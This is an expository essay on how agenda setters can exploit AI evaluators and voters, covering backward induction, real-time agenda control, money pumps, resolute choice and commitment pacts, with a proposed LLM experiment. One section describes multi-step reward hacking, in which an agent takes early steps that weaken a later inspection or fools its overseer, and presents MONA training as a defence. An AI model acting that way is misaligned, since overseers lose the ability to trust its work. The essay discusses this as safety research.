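A model can't reason backwards from a last vote that it doesn't know about. A correction in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) shows how easily researchers can miss this. The models in the study played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated about 90% of the time to the end. The first version compared this with the prediction for players who know when the game ends. But the prompts didn't include the number of rounds, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison.

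Many deployed evaluators have even less information. An AI judge usually sees two outputs and isn't told which candidate the winner will face next. Capponi and colleagues' DAO voter also got no forecast of later proposals. A model in either position would vote myopically even if it could plan well.

Memory and forecasts protect against different exploits. An agent that remembers its earlier trades can stop a money pump without predicting any offer. But memory doesn't help Omar the first time the secretary proposes the gym, because he needs to know that the café comes next.

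Instructions can also prevent look-ahead even when the model has all the information. Telling an evaluator to judge each proposal on its own merits keeps irrelevant history out of its decisions and makes them easier to check, but following that instruction also means ignoring what the secretary will do next.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

No published study seems to have tested an agenda setter against AI evaluators over several rounds. Fuad Ali's bargaining games come closest, but each ended with one final offer, so the voters had no later proposal to foresee.

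The club's three options would be enough for a first test. Each model would vote for a client who earns 2 points from their first choice, 1 from their second and nothing from their third. The researchers should put the tested model in the place of the member whose first vote depends on looking ahead, and score only that vote. They could then vary what the model knows:

| What the model receives | What its vote would show |
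|---|---|
| Its client's ranking, the current proposal and the default | how it votes when the deployment hides the agenda |
| The same, plus the later proposals and the other members' rankings | whether it looks ahead unprompted |
| All of this, plus an instruction to predict the final outcome before voting | whether it can look ahead when asked |

If votes improved only in the last row, a better prompt might be enough, but an improvement in the second row would mean that the deployment had been the problem.

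A model might also pass by rejecting whatever proposal comes first. To check for this, the researchers could use the version of the club in which the gym is the Condorcet winner, so that Omar should vote for it whether or not he looks ahead. They should also ask the model to predict the outcome after each vote in the first two conditions. The predictions would show whether a model that votes for the gym expects to get one or correctly predicts the café and votes for the gym anyway, which are different problems.

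With 200 independent games in each condition, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The researchers should also record missing answers as missing. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study, a limit on response length made some models return empty answers. The software replaced these with fixed moves, which invalidated all of one model's results.

A second test could let the setter choose in real time how to divide 100 points. Against perfectly myopic evaluators, the setter should get 97 points in three rounds. Its actual total would show how much of that advantage it keeps against real models, which may vote inconsistently or refuse divisions that seem unfair.

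### Why designers may want myopia

Myopia can also be a safety measure. Suppose an AI agent writes software over many steps, and its training rewards it when the finished program passes inspection. It might learn to take an early step that makes the inspection easier to fool. This is an example of *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers didn't want.

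*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", describes a way to discourage this. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. *MONA* trains each action only on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An early step that quietly weakens a later inspection earns nothing extra unless the overseer approves of it, so the agent has no reason to learn such schemes. It may still learn to fool the overseer within a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem to fix. The idea has older roots in Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly.

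Training of this kind doesn't have to produce a myopic evaluator, because the overseer can provide the foresight. Suppose an AI delegate votes for Omar, who values the gym at 2, the reading room at 1 and the café at 0. Voting for the gym earns an immediate reward of 2, and voting against it earns 1. If the overseer thinks the café will replace the gym with probability q, its approval for the gym is −2q, the expected loss. The delegate learns to reject the gym if

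2 − 2q < 1, which means q > 1/2.

The delegate therefore resists exploitation only as well as its overseer predicts the agenda. If the secretary hides its plan and the overseer estimates a 25% chance of a café, the gym scores 1.5 and the delegate votes for it.

Ordinary training over whole sequences of votes wouldn't depend on the overseer in this way. A delegate that kept ending up with a café could learn to reject the gym even if nobody had foreseen the secretary's plan. But the same training would also reward it for any early move that made its overseer easier to mislead later.

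## Look-ahead as a defence, and when it fails

Omar could save the club's reading room by looking ahead and voting against the gym, even though it was his favourite. If better training or prompts made every AI evaluator reason this way, agenda setters would lose much of their power, provided they had to announce all their proposals in advance. But if they can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote, evaluators who look ahead perfectly may end up with exactly the same outcome as myopic ones.

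### Working back from the last vote

Robin Farquharson set out the theory of look-ahead in *Theory of Voting* (1969), and Richard McKelvey and Richard Niemi gave it a general form for two-way votes in 1978. Reasoning from the last vote to the first, as Omar does, is called *backward induction*. A longer agenda can be drawn as a tree in which each fork is a vote and each tip is a final outcome. A voter who looks ahead replaces each of the last forks with the outcome a majority prefers there, then does the same for the forks before them until one outcome is left.

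The method assumes that the members know each other's rankings and that each member votes as if their own vote will decide the result. Without the second assumption, a result in which everyone votes for an option they all dislike could be stable, because no single member can change it by voting differently.

Ali and colleagues use an example with four options, where z is the default and the setter has no vote.

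| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

One majority prefers y to the default, z, another prefers x to y, and a third prefers w to x. If the voters are myopic, the setter can therefore propose y, then x, then w, and all three proposals pass. The setter gets its first choice, w, although all three voters prefer z to w.

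### What an announced agenda can achieve

Now suppose the voters look ahead and the setter announces the same three proposals in advance. In the last vote, w would beat x but lose to y or z. If x passed the second vote, w would therefore be the final outcome. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they would reject x if y were the default. If z were the default, all three would reject x, because they prefer z to w. The first vote is then a choice between y and z as the final outcome. Voters 2 and 3 choose y, which is only the setter's third choice.

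The setter can do better by announcing x first and y second. If x passes, it then beats y. If x fails, y beats z. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 choose x. Voter 1 likes z best but votes against it, because keeping z in the first vote would lead to y, voter 1's last choice.

No fixed agenda of this kind can produce w. Option A *covers* option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. Here z covers w, because z beats w and so does y, the only option that beats z. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that when voters look ahead, the best outcome a setter can get from a fixed amendment agenda is its favourite among the options that the default doesn't cover. The main conclusion of an early version of the paper, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), is that the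 rules for constructing agendas limit what majorities can choose.

The limit exists because, under a fixed agenda, what happens after a proposal passes doesn't depend on what it replaced, so each proposal leads to one particular outcome if it passes. At least one of these outcomes must beat the default, or the members would reject every proposal. Working back from the last vote also shows that the final result beats all the other outcomes. It must therefore beat the default directly or beat another outcome that does.

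A myopic panel can follow a majority path of any length, but one that looks ahead can follow at most two steps. Looking ahead would have protected the club's budget for books and furniture, because the secretary needed at least three steps to reach the plan it wanted. Feld, Grofman and Miller credit McKelvey with the general version of this result, in which the size of the yolk limits how far the uncovered options can spread.

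The setter that proposed only x and y left out w, but some setters must include every option and can only choose the order. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out exactly which options such a setter can make win under an amendment procedure, and found that an uncovered option may not be one of them.

These limits depend on what the voters know. According to *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* (1988), the two-step limit can fail when voters are unsure of each other's preferences, and a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best.

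### Why another procedure can undo the protection

The limit also depends on the amendment procedure, as *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objected. It can be very different under the successive procedure, where the first proposal to pass is final.

Suppose the setter announces that it will propose w, then x, then y. If the voters reject w and x, y will beat the status quo, z. Rejecting x therefore leads to y, and a majority prefers x to y. Rejecting w therefore leads to x, and a majority prefers w to x. So w passes on the first vote, even though every voter prefers z to w.

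Myopic voters would instead compare each proposal with z, reject w unanimously, reject x by two votes to one, and then accept y. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer y to w, so looking ahead has hurt a majority of the panel.

The same trick works with longer paths. If a majority path leads from the default to an option, the setter can announce the options on the path in reverse order, starting with the one it wants. Each option then passes because rejecting it would lead to the next one.

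### When the setter can respond to each vote

Omar's defence of the reading room worked because the secretary had only two proposals, a gym and then a café. Suppose the secretary still makes two proposals but can choose the second after seeing the first vote. If the members reject the gym, the secretary can propose it again. Ruth and Omar will then accept the gym, because no vote follows the second one.

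Tess can no longer save the reading room by voting against the gym, because the gym would only pass later. If it passes now, the café will replace it, and she prefers the café to the gym. Ruth and Tess therefore vote for the gym and then for the café, so the secretary wins even though the members look ahead perfectly.

But the secretary must be willing to propose the gym a second time. If it prefers the reading room, the members know it won't propose the gym again, so Omar and Tess can safely reject the gym. The secretary's power therefore depends on its second choice as well as its first.

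Ali and colleagues turn this into a general test. For any default p, let φ(p) be the setter's favourite among p itself and the options that a majority prefers to p. The setter can improve on p in a single vote unless φ(p) = p. A problem is *manipulable* if the setter can do this for every option except its own favourite. The four-option example is manipulable, since φ(z) = y, φ(y) = x and φ(x) = w.

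The main theorem assumes a finite number of options, n, and that no one is indifferent between any two of them. With at least n − 1 rounds of real-time agenda control, the setter gets its favourite option from every default if and only if the problem is manipulable.

The proof shows that T rounds starting from a default d end at φᵀ(d), the result of applying φ T times to d.

- **One round.** Voters compare the proposal with d. The setter proposes the best option that can pass, which is φ(d).
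- **One more round.** Suppose the claim holds for T − 1 rounds, and let r = φᵀ⁻¹(d). If the voters reject the first of T proposals, they end up with r. They will accept a proposal only if it leads to something a majority prefers to r, so the setter can't do better than φ(r). It can get φ(r) by proposing φ(d), because T − 1 further applications of φ then lead to φᵀ(d), which is the same as φ(r).

Each time φ changes the default, the setter gets something it likes more, so the default never returns to an earlier option. After at most n − 1 changes, the process reaches an option that the setter can't improve on. In a manipulable problem, the only such option is the setter's favourite. If the problem isn't manipulable, there is at least one other such option, and a panel that starts there stays there.

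For the four options, this gives the following outcomes.

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

With three rounds, the setter therefore gets w from any default. It can make the same proposals that worked on myopic voters (y, then x, then w), but different voters support them. Voters 1 and 3 now pass all three, because each time the real choice is between w and x. In the first vote, voter 1 votes to replace its favourite option with its least favourite, and voter 3 does the same in the second.

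All three voters would be better off if they rejected everything and kept z. But if z survived until the last vote, the setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it. Everyone can foresee this, so keeping z isn't a real option unless the voters can bind themselves in advance to refuse y.

The setter could skip the gradual path and propose w in the first round. Voters 1 and 3 would accept it because rejecting it leads to x. The record would then show a majority replacing z with an option that nobody on the panel prefers to it.

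Someone who knew the voters' rankings could tell from such votes that they were looking ahead. But Austen-Smith (1987) showed that voters who look ahead cast the same votes as sincere ones when the agenda emerges from strategic choices under an amendment procedure and everyone knows everyone's preferences.

### Panels where only some members look ahead

In the previous examples, a setter with a fixed agenda had to know whether the members were myopic. A setter that can adapt needs to know less. If it always proposes the best option that would pass in a final vote, it gets the same result from an entirely myopic panel as from one that looks ahead perfectly.

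Ali and colleagues don't settle what happens when voters are partly sophisticated, but suspect that the answer depends on how their sophistication is modelled and whether it differs between voters. We can work out the answer for the four-option example if we assume that some voters are completely myopic, and that the setter and the other voters know which ones. With three rounds, the setter can get the following.

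| Voters who look ahead | Best outcome the setter can get |
|---|---|
| None, only 1, both 1 and 3, or all three | w |
| Only 2, or both 1 and 2 | x |
| Only 3, or both 2 and 3 | y |

The panel resists best when voter 3 looks ahead and voter 1 doesn't. Voter 1 rejects y because it ranks z first. Voter 3 ranks y first but predicts that accepting it early would lead to w or x, so it also votes no until the last round. It accepts y in that round, when the setter can no longer replace it.

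If voter 1 then learns to look ahead too, the setter gets w again. Voter 1 gains because it prefers w to y, but voters 2 and 3 lose. Improving one evaluator's reasoning can therefore make a panel easier to exploit.

### Dividing a hundred points with foresight

When A, B and C each started with 33 points and were myopic, the setter raised its share from 1 to 97 in three votes. Suppose the three voters now look ahead, but still vote yes only if they expect to gain.

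| Proposal | A | B | C | Setter | Votes yes if myopic | Votes yes if looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 | A and B | B and C |
| Second | 35 | 0 | 1 | 64 | A and C | B and C |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | B and C | B and C |

The same proposals pass, but B and C now support all of them. At each vote, passing the proposal leads to the last row, and rejecting it leads to the division in the second row. B expects 1 point if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails, while C expects 2 if it passes and 1 if it fails. In the first vote, C supports a proposal that would take away everything it has, because it would end up with less if the proposal failed.

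This assumes that when two evaluators can be won over with the same number of points, the setter always gives the points to the one whose letter comes first, and that everyone knows this. The assumption matters in the second vote. If the second proposal fails, the setter can win over either A or B with 35 points. B votes yes because it knows that A would get them. If B thought it had an even chance of getting the 35 points, it would vote no, and so would A.

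How evaluators vote when they are indifferent between two outcomes can matter too. Ali and colleagues study a version where the setter can divide the total as finely as it likes, so it can leave evaluators exactly indifferent. If indifferent evaluators always vote yes, the setter takes all 100 points in three rounds. But if they vote yes only in the last two rounds and no in earlier ones, the setter gets 67 points however many rounds there are, and one evaluator keeps its 33.

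Ali and colleagues call this second pattern "capricious" because voters resolve the same tie differently depending on the round. Their theorem for continuous choices excludes it. How an AI evaluator responds when it is indifferent may depend on a detail of its instructions, and here that detail changes the outcome by a third of the points.

### Where the setter's power stops

If all the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, the problem usually isn't manipulable. When an option is between the setter's ideal and the median evaluator's ideal, no change can benefit both, because moving it towards one ideal moves it away from the other. This is why the storage vendor couldn't move a default of 70, which was already above the agent's ideal.

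With two issues, the problem is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the evaluators' ideal points. The secretary's ideal of $40 extra each for books and furniture lies outside the triangle formed by Ruth's, Omar's and Tess's ideal points, so it meets this condition. If the members look ahead, we can use φ to calculate how far the secretary can move the budget. Starting from $10 extra for each, a single vote could move it to about $22 extra for books and $26 for furniture. With two or more votes, it ends up at about $24 for each.

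At that point, Omar wants to shift money towards books, Tess wants to shift it towards furniture, and Ruth wants neither. So no change that brings the plan closer to the secretary's ideal will win a majority. Look-ahead has protected the members from the $40 plan, but Ruth and Tess still like the result less than the budget they started with.

Even this protection almost always fails when there are three or more issues. Ali and colleagues prove that if evaluators care about distance from their ideal points, almost every arrangement of those points is then manipulable. With three issues, an arrangement is manipulable if no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in the same plane.

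The reason is that a small sideways step, at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal, leaves the setter almost as well off. With two issues, the setter can only step left or right, and the evaluators can balance each other as Omar and Tess do. With three issues, the setter can step sideways in any direction on a plane, and at least one direction will almost always please a majority. The setter takes that step and adds an even smaller one towards its own ideal.

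The secretary could therefore gain by tying the budget to another question, such as the club's opening hours, even if the current hours are the ones the secretary wants.

Similarly, every problem becomes manipulable if the setter can attach payments between the people involved to any proposal. The final outcome doesn't have to include any payments, because being able to offer them along the way is enough.

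Supermajority rules slow the setter down but don't stop it. When the panel is dividing something valuable and q of its n members must approve each proposal, with q less than n, the setter needs at most n / (n − q) rounds, rounded up. With nine members, that is at most three rounds if six must agree and nine if eight must.

A veto ensures that the final outcome is no worse than the default for the member who holds it, because each application of φ has to satisfy that member. If only A had a veto in the points example, A would keep at least 33 points, but the setter could still take nearly everything from B and C.

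When a problem isn't manipulable, the freedom to adapt can hurt the setter. Suppose x now beats w and z, w beats y, and the setter's ranking and the other results that matter stay the same. A setter that announces w and then y in advance gets w, because rejecting w leads to y, which a majority likes less. With real-time control, the voters know that if they reject w, the setter will propose x, because it prefers x to y. Because x beats w, they reject w and wait for x. The setter would be better off if it could commit to proposing y after a rejection, even though it would then prefer to propose x.

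### Deadlines

The setter's power in these examples also depends on a known last round. In the third round of the four-option example, the setter can offer w and nobody can reopen the question. In a shorter process, it can offer x in the last round, and the voters can trust that it won't replace x with w afterwards.

Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied bargaining with no fixed end. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, the process stops when the setter proposes the current default or the voters reject a proposal. Ali and colleagues apply this rule to their four options:

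- If w is the default, the setter keeps it.
- If x is the default, the setter proposes w, which passes.
- If y is the default, the voters know that accepting either x or w would end in w. A majority prefers y to w, so y stays.
- If z is the default, the setter proposes y. The voters know that y will last, and a majority accepts it.

Starting from z, the setter therefore gets only y, whereas with three rounds the setter would get w. Voters can safely accept y because they will be able to defend it against later proposals. In general, this open-ended process ends at either the default or something that a majority prefers to it.

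Several rounds with a deadline therefore leave a setter at least as well off as a single round would, while an open-ended process leaves the setter no better off. If no deadline exists, the setter may benefit from creating one, for example by declaring a crisis or attaching the proposal to a decision that has a date.

The deadline doesn't have to be known from the beginning. When a panel divides something by simple majority, three rounds' notice is enough for the setter to take everything. An AI panel that can vote many times a second could easily have three rounds left after its members learn when the process ends.

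### The last proposer

Letting the evaluators make proposals themselves is not a reliable remedy. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2004), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, found that this can shift the power to whoever proposes last.

Suppose five members each have a project that would be worth 10 to its owner and cost every member about 1. The costs differ slightly: members 1 and 2 have the cheapest projects, and member 5 has the most expensive. The default is to fund nothing. If only member 5 can make a proposal, it needs two other votes, so it combines its own project with those of members 1 and 2. Those three members then gain about 7 each, and the other two lose about 3 each.

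Now member 4 makes the first proposal, which is also to fund projects 1, 2 and 5. Members 3, 4 and 5 vote for it, while members 1 and 2 vote against it, even though it includes their own projects. Once it has passed, member 5 proposes funding project 5 alone. Members 3 and 4 agree, because they would then pay for one project instead of three.

Members 1 and 2 opposed the first proposal because they foresaw this. If it had failed, member 5 would have had to include their projects to win a majority. Members 3 and 4 supported it to avoid that, since they wanted to pay for as few projects as possible. In the end, member 5 is about 9 better off than if the group had never met, and the other four members are each about 1 worse off.

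Bernheim and colleagues point out that member 5 must be free to choose its last proposal after seeing the first result. If member 5 had to announce project 5 in advance, the other four members would reject every proposal that led to it and fund nothing.

For groups of five or more and projects of broadly similar cost, the last proposer provably gets only its own project whenever more than a bare majority of the members can make proposals, or whenever the last proposer also has an earlier turn. Giving more members the right to propose can therefore concentrate power. But if a Condorcet winner exists, letting more members propose helps, because the Condorcet winner is certain to win once a majority of the members can each make a proposal.

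They also acknowledge that people may not reason through so many steps. In the centipede game, a standard test of backward induction, players usually don't behave as the theory predicts. But in a large group, the last proposer can get its way with only a few rounds. With 101 members, projects of similar cost and three rounds, it does so in at least 99.5% of the possible orders of proposers, provided that nobody proposes twice in a row.

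Members also need little notice for the last proposer to win. When the order is random and members learn each proposer's identity one round ahead, the last proposer still wins at least 99% of the time if members learn of the deadline when three rounds remain. If they learn of it only when two rounds remain, this minimum falls to about 49%. Bernheim and colleagues therefore suggest that uncertainty about the procedure might weaken the last proposer, but they leave this for later research.

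### Promises that only forward-looking voters believe

When decision-makers look ahead, a setter can also bargain with them by promising or withholding future rewards. In *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, Dahm and Glazer (2015) describe a setter that uses such promises to pass a proposal that hurts everyone who votes on it.

In the model, a setter makes one proposal to three legislators in each of two periods. Each proposal would tax every legislator 3 and let the setter decide how to spend the 9 (amounts here are nine times those in the model). If a proposal fails, nobody pays anything.

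In the second period, the setter needs two votes. It gives 3 each to two legislators, who break even, and keeps 3 for itself. The third legislator loses 3. The setter doesn't care which legislator it leaves out, so in the first period it can credibly threaten to leave out anyone who votes against it.

It then proposes to keep all 9 in the first period. Each legislator who expects the other two to vote yes knows that the proposal will pass regardless of its own vote. Voting yes gives the legislator a two-thirds chance of receiving 3 in the second period, while voting no gives it no chance. All three therefore vote yes. Over the two periods, each pays 6 in tax and expects to get back 2, for an average loss of 4.

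Myopic legislators would reject the first proposal, since they would lose 3 and gain nothing from it. They would still accept the second, so their average loss would be only 1.

The threat works even when the setter offers little, because no single vote decides the result. If the legislators can coordinate so that some votes become decisive, or if they vote one after another, the setter has to offer more. Assuming they value the future as much as the present, the setter must then pay each of them 1.5 in the first period and can keep only 4.5. Even so, the legislators still approve a proposal that leaves all of them worse off.

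A secret ballot doesn't necessarily help. If some legislators may be replaced between the periods, the setter can threaten to favour the newcomers unless the first vote is unanimous. Requiring unanimity in the second period removes this threat, because the setter then needs every vote and can't leave anyone out.

Legislators who expect to keep meeting may also protect themselves by refusing every exploitative proposal. In Dahm and Glazer's model, this works only if they care enough about the future and will punish any legislator who approves such a proposal. They punish by approving the setter's next few exploitative proposals, which harms them as much as the legislator being punished.

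## Commitment as a defence

In the four-option example, the voters all preferred z to w, but they couldn't keep z unless they could stop themselves from accepting y later. They needed *commitment*, the ability to bind themselves in advance to a rule or plan for answering later proposals.

A single evaluator can face the same problem with its own later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

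### Three ways of choosing over time

Take the agent that prefers laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A, and the setter plans to offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $1 each time. If the agent refuses an offer, the series ends. It could approach the series in three ways:

- A *myopic* agent accepts all three swaps and gets A back, $3 poorer.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction and treats them as fixed, so it takes C and refuses B.
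- A *resolute* agent chooses a plan for the whole series and keeps to it, even if it would later prefer to deviate. It might also plan to take C and stop. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) shows that the sophisticated agent escapes the money pump only because refusing an offer ends the series. If the setter instead has three chances to make an offer and repeats any offer the agent refuses, the result depends only on how many swaps the agent accepts.

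| Swaps accepted | Laptop | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $0 |
| 1 | C | $1 |
| 2 | B | $2 |
| 3 | A | $3 |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it, but prefers the first row to the last. At the setter's third chance, it will accept any swap offered, since one more swap always brings something it prefers. It can foresee this at the second chance, so it accepts then too, because refusing would only leave it with one swap fewer in the end. At the first chance, it expects to accept two more swaps whatever it does now, so it is choosing between the last row and the one above. It chooses the last, knowingly paying $3 for its own laptop. Rabinowicz proves that this works for cycles of any length and any number of chances, provided the fees never outweigh the agent's preference for the next option.

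A resolute agent compares all four rows before it starts. It won't plan to pay $3 for A when it could keep A for free. If it decides on C, it accepts the first swap and then refuses B, however often the setter repeats the offer.

This defence works only if the agent finds at least one of the four results acceptable when it considers them together. If it finds none acceptable, no plan is justified, and Rabinowicz calls the cycle "vicious". A designer could prevent this by adding a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the cheapest option in the cycle.

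In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) criticise backward induction for assuming that an agent would still act rationally after an irrational choice. Their own money pump, in which the agent is charged the fee first, relies on weaker assumptions. A resolute agent escapes this pump too, by planning to keep A and refusing every offer.

### Is it rational to keep the plan?

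When the resolute agent refuses B, it acts against its own preference, because it owns C and likes B more. Critics object that this is irrational, because the agent now has to choose between B and C, whatever reasons it had for making the plan.

McClennen answers that adopting a plan changes how the agent judges its later options, so that by the time the setter offers B, the agent prefers to keep C. But if an agent has to change its preferences to avoid losing money, its original preferences were probably flawed.

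Another possible reply is that the past can matter in its own right. Doody argues in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* that people can reasonably continue a project because of what they have already put into it. As social creatures, they may want others to be able to tell a story about them in which things didn't go badly. That desire is a less convincing reason for a program that buys laptops to stick with its earlier choices.

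Rabinowicz takes a middle position. Keeping to a plan is a useful form of self-control, but an agent can lack it and still be rational at every moment. A wise agent considers only plans that it expects to carry out. For the same reason, the owner of an AI agent should test whether it keeps to its plans before relying on those plans.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises the question of whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. It treats a decision-maker as a series of selves, who can cooperate either by ruling out some later choices or by following the recommendations of earlier selves. An AI agent could do the first with a program that blocks certain purchases, and the second by reading instructions it had saved earlier.

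### Rules that remember

An agent can also protect itself without making a plan. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

This stops the pump for incomplete preferences, in which the agent swaps its laptop for a tablet and then the tablet for a scratched laptop. The agent may accept the tablet, but it must then refuse the scratched laptop because it prefers the unscratched one it gave up.

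Even a myopic agent can follow this rule, because it only has to remember past options, not predict future ones. As long as refusing an offer leaves the agent with what it already has, it can never end up with an option it likes less than one it had earlier.

The rule also stops the persistent pump. After swapping A for C, the agent refuses B because it has given up A, which it prefers to B. But here the rule makes the agent act against its preference for B over C, so the objection to resolute choice applies again.

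Thornley argues that this never happens to an agent that has transitive preferences, knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards. Suppose the agent has given up a new laptop and must now choose between a scratched laptop and a phone. The rule would hurt the agent if it forbade the scratched laptop and left only a phone that the agent liked even less. But since the agent's preferences are transitive, it would also like the phone less than the new laptop. It would have foreseen that both options were worse than the new laptop, and would have kept the new laptop.

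An agent that can't foresee the offers is less safe. Suppose it swaps its laptop for a tablet, and the seller then recalls the tablet and offers only the scratched laptop as a replacement. The rule would make the agent refuse, leaving it with nothing. *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* (Petersen, 2023) describes a more flexible version. The agent first rules out any option that is worse than another it has now, and uses its memory only to choose among the rest. It would take the scratched laptop, which is better than nothing. Petersen proves that planning with this version protects agents with incomplete preferences from foreseeable losses, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

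### Does history matter too much?

Suppose two agents with the same preferences each own a tablet, and a seller offers both of them the scratched laptop. The rule makes one agent refuse because it used to own a new laptop, but lets the other accept because it has only ever owned the tablet. Gustafsson objects that the first agent has no reason to care about an option it can no longer have, since the scratched laptop isn't worse than anything now available. Thornley's argument suggests the reply that the agent loses nothing by choosing based on its history, because it has no preference between the tablet and the scratched laptop.

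Some dependence on history may be unavoidable. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents whose patience changes over time. It proves that in some environments, an agent with a resolute policy has to choose differently in the same situation depending on how it got there. A stateless voter, such as the one Capponi and colleagues built for DAOs, couldn't do this unless another program supplied the history.

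A setter can also attack the agent's memory. The setter could approach a new copy of the agent that has no record of earlier trades, or describe the scratched laptop so differently that the agent doesn't recognise it as a worse version of the old one.

Sharing property creates another weakness. Rabinowicz describes a couple who own things jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. Although neither has cyclic preferences, a trader can get the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, charging a fee each time. If the wife followed Thornley's rule, she would refuse the last swap, because it would leave her with x minus the fees and she had already given up x with no fees deducted. But the couple would then be left with z, which she likes least. Two AI agents that spend from the same account would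 have the same problem unless they shared a record of past trades and agreed on which outcomes were worse.

### Does the rule complete the agent's preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
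|---|---|---|---|
| John | pepperoni | mushroom | anchovy |
| David | anchovy | pepperoni | mushroom |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the switch, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could instead agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, choosing the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want. Under this contract, they may act as though they had one complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

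Petersen replies that choosing one option over another doesn't show that the agent prefers it. An agent that picks a tablet over a new laptop today might pick the laptop if it faced the same choice again. In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that once the agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

They are partly talking about different things. An agent that has given up a new laptop does behave as if it preferred the tablet to a scratched laptop, but the rule never makes it favour the tablet over the new laptop. Petersen proves that, even when offers are unexpected, an agent whose options fall into separate groups that it can't compare with each other remains free to choose the best option from any group.

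This dispute matters little to an owner who only wants to avoid losses, because a complete ranking and a good memory both stop the AI from accepting the scratched laptop. It matters more for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

### A pact between two evaluators

Panel members can also make commitments to each other. Suppose the myopic evaluators A, B and C again start with 33 points each and the setter with 1, but A and B bind themselves to reject any proposal that leaves either with less than 33.

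The setter can still propose 34 each for A and B, nothing for C and 32 for itself, and A and B will accept. To win another vote, the setter would have to give at least two evaluators more than they have now while keeping A and B at 33 or above. That would leave it at most 31 points, so it stops at 32.

The pact protects A and B but leaves C with nothing, when C would have had 2 points without it. If all three had joined, no proposal could have passed, because the setter has only 1 point to give away and needs two yes votes. But A and B each get one more point by leaving C out.

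The setter next offers A 35 points, B nothing and C 1 point, keeping 64 for itself. A and C would each gain a point. If more votes follow, A will regret accepting, because the setter can then win over B and C and take all of A's points. But if this is the last vote, A gains a point by betraying B.

A small penalty for breaking the pact wouldn't be enough. If A had to lose 10 points, the setter could offer it 45 and still keep 54. In the last vote, the penalty must be at least 32 points to leave the setter with nothing to gain. If another vote follows, the setter could give a myopic A 99 points and C 1, then take those points back with the help of B and C, assuming B is free to vote as it likes once A has broken the pact. Only a penalty of at least 65 points would stop A from accepting.

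The voters in the four-option example have a similar problem. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer y to w, so they could agree to reject everything until the last vote and then accept y. But with two votes left, voter 2 would be tempted to accept y early, because the setter would then replace it with x, voter 2's favourite. Voter 3 likes x least, so it would rather accept w in the first vote than risk getting x. Voter 2 therefore ends up with w, its last choice, because it can't credibly promise to reject y when two votes are left.

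Resoluteness could help members keep a pact, but it may not be enough. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) analyses a game in which one party decides whether to accept a contract and the other then decides whether to keep it. A resolute party can gain by planning to comply, because this gives the other a reason to accept. But it may still plan smaller breaches that leave the contract worth accepting. For example, B would end up with 1 point without the pact, so it might still join even if it expected A to cheat it out of some of its 34. The paper concludes that institutions may still have to provide incentives for full compliance.

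### Holding out against a single seller

Commitment can also help an evaluator win some of the surplus. The storage agent, which had 20 terabytes and wanted 50, ended up with 80. Suppose it binds itself to refuse anything above 55, and the vendor knows this. The vendor will offer 55, because that is still more than 20. The agent ends up 5 terabytes from its ideal instead of 30.

This only works if the vendor can supply 55. If its next plan after 20 is 70, the agent refuses it and stays 30 terabytes from its ideal, when accepting would have left it only 20 terabytes away. The agent could make an exception for this case, but then the vendor would have a reason to claim it had no smaller plan.

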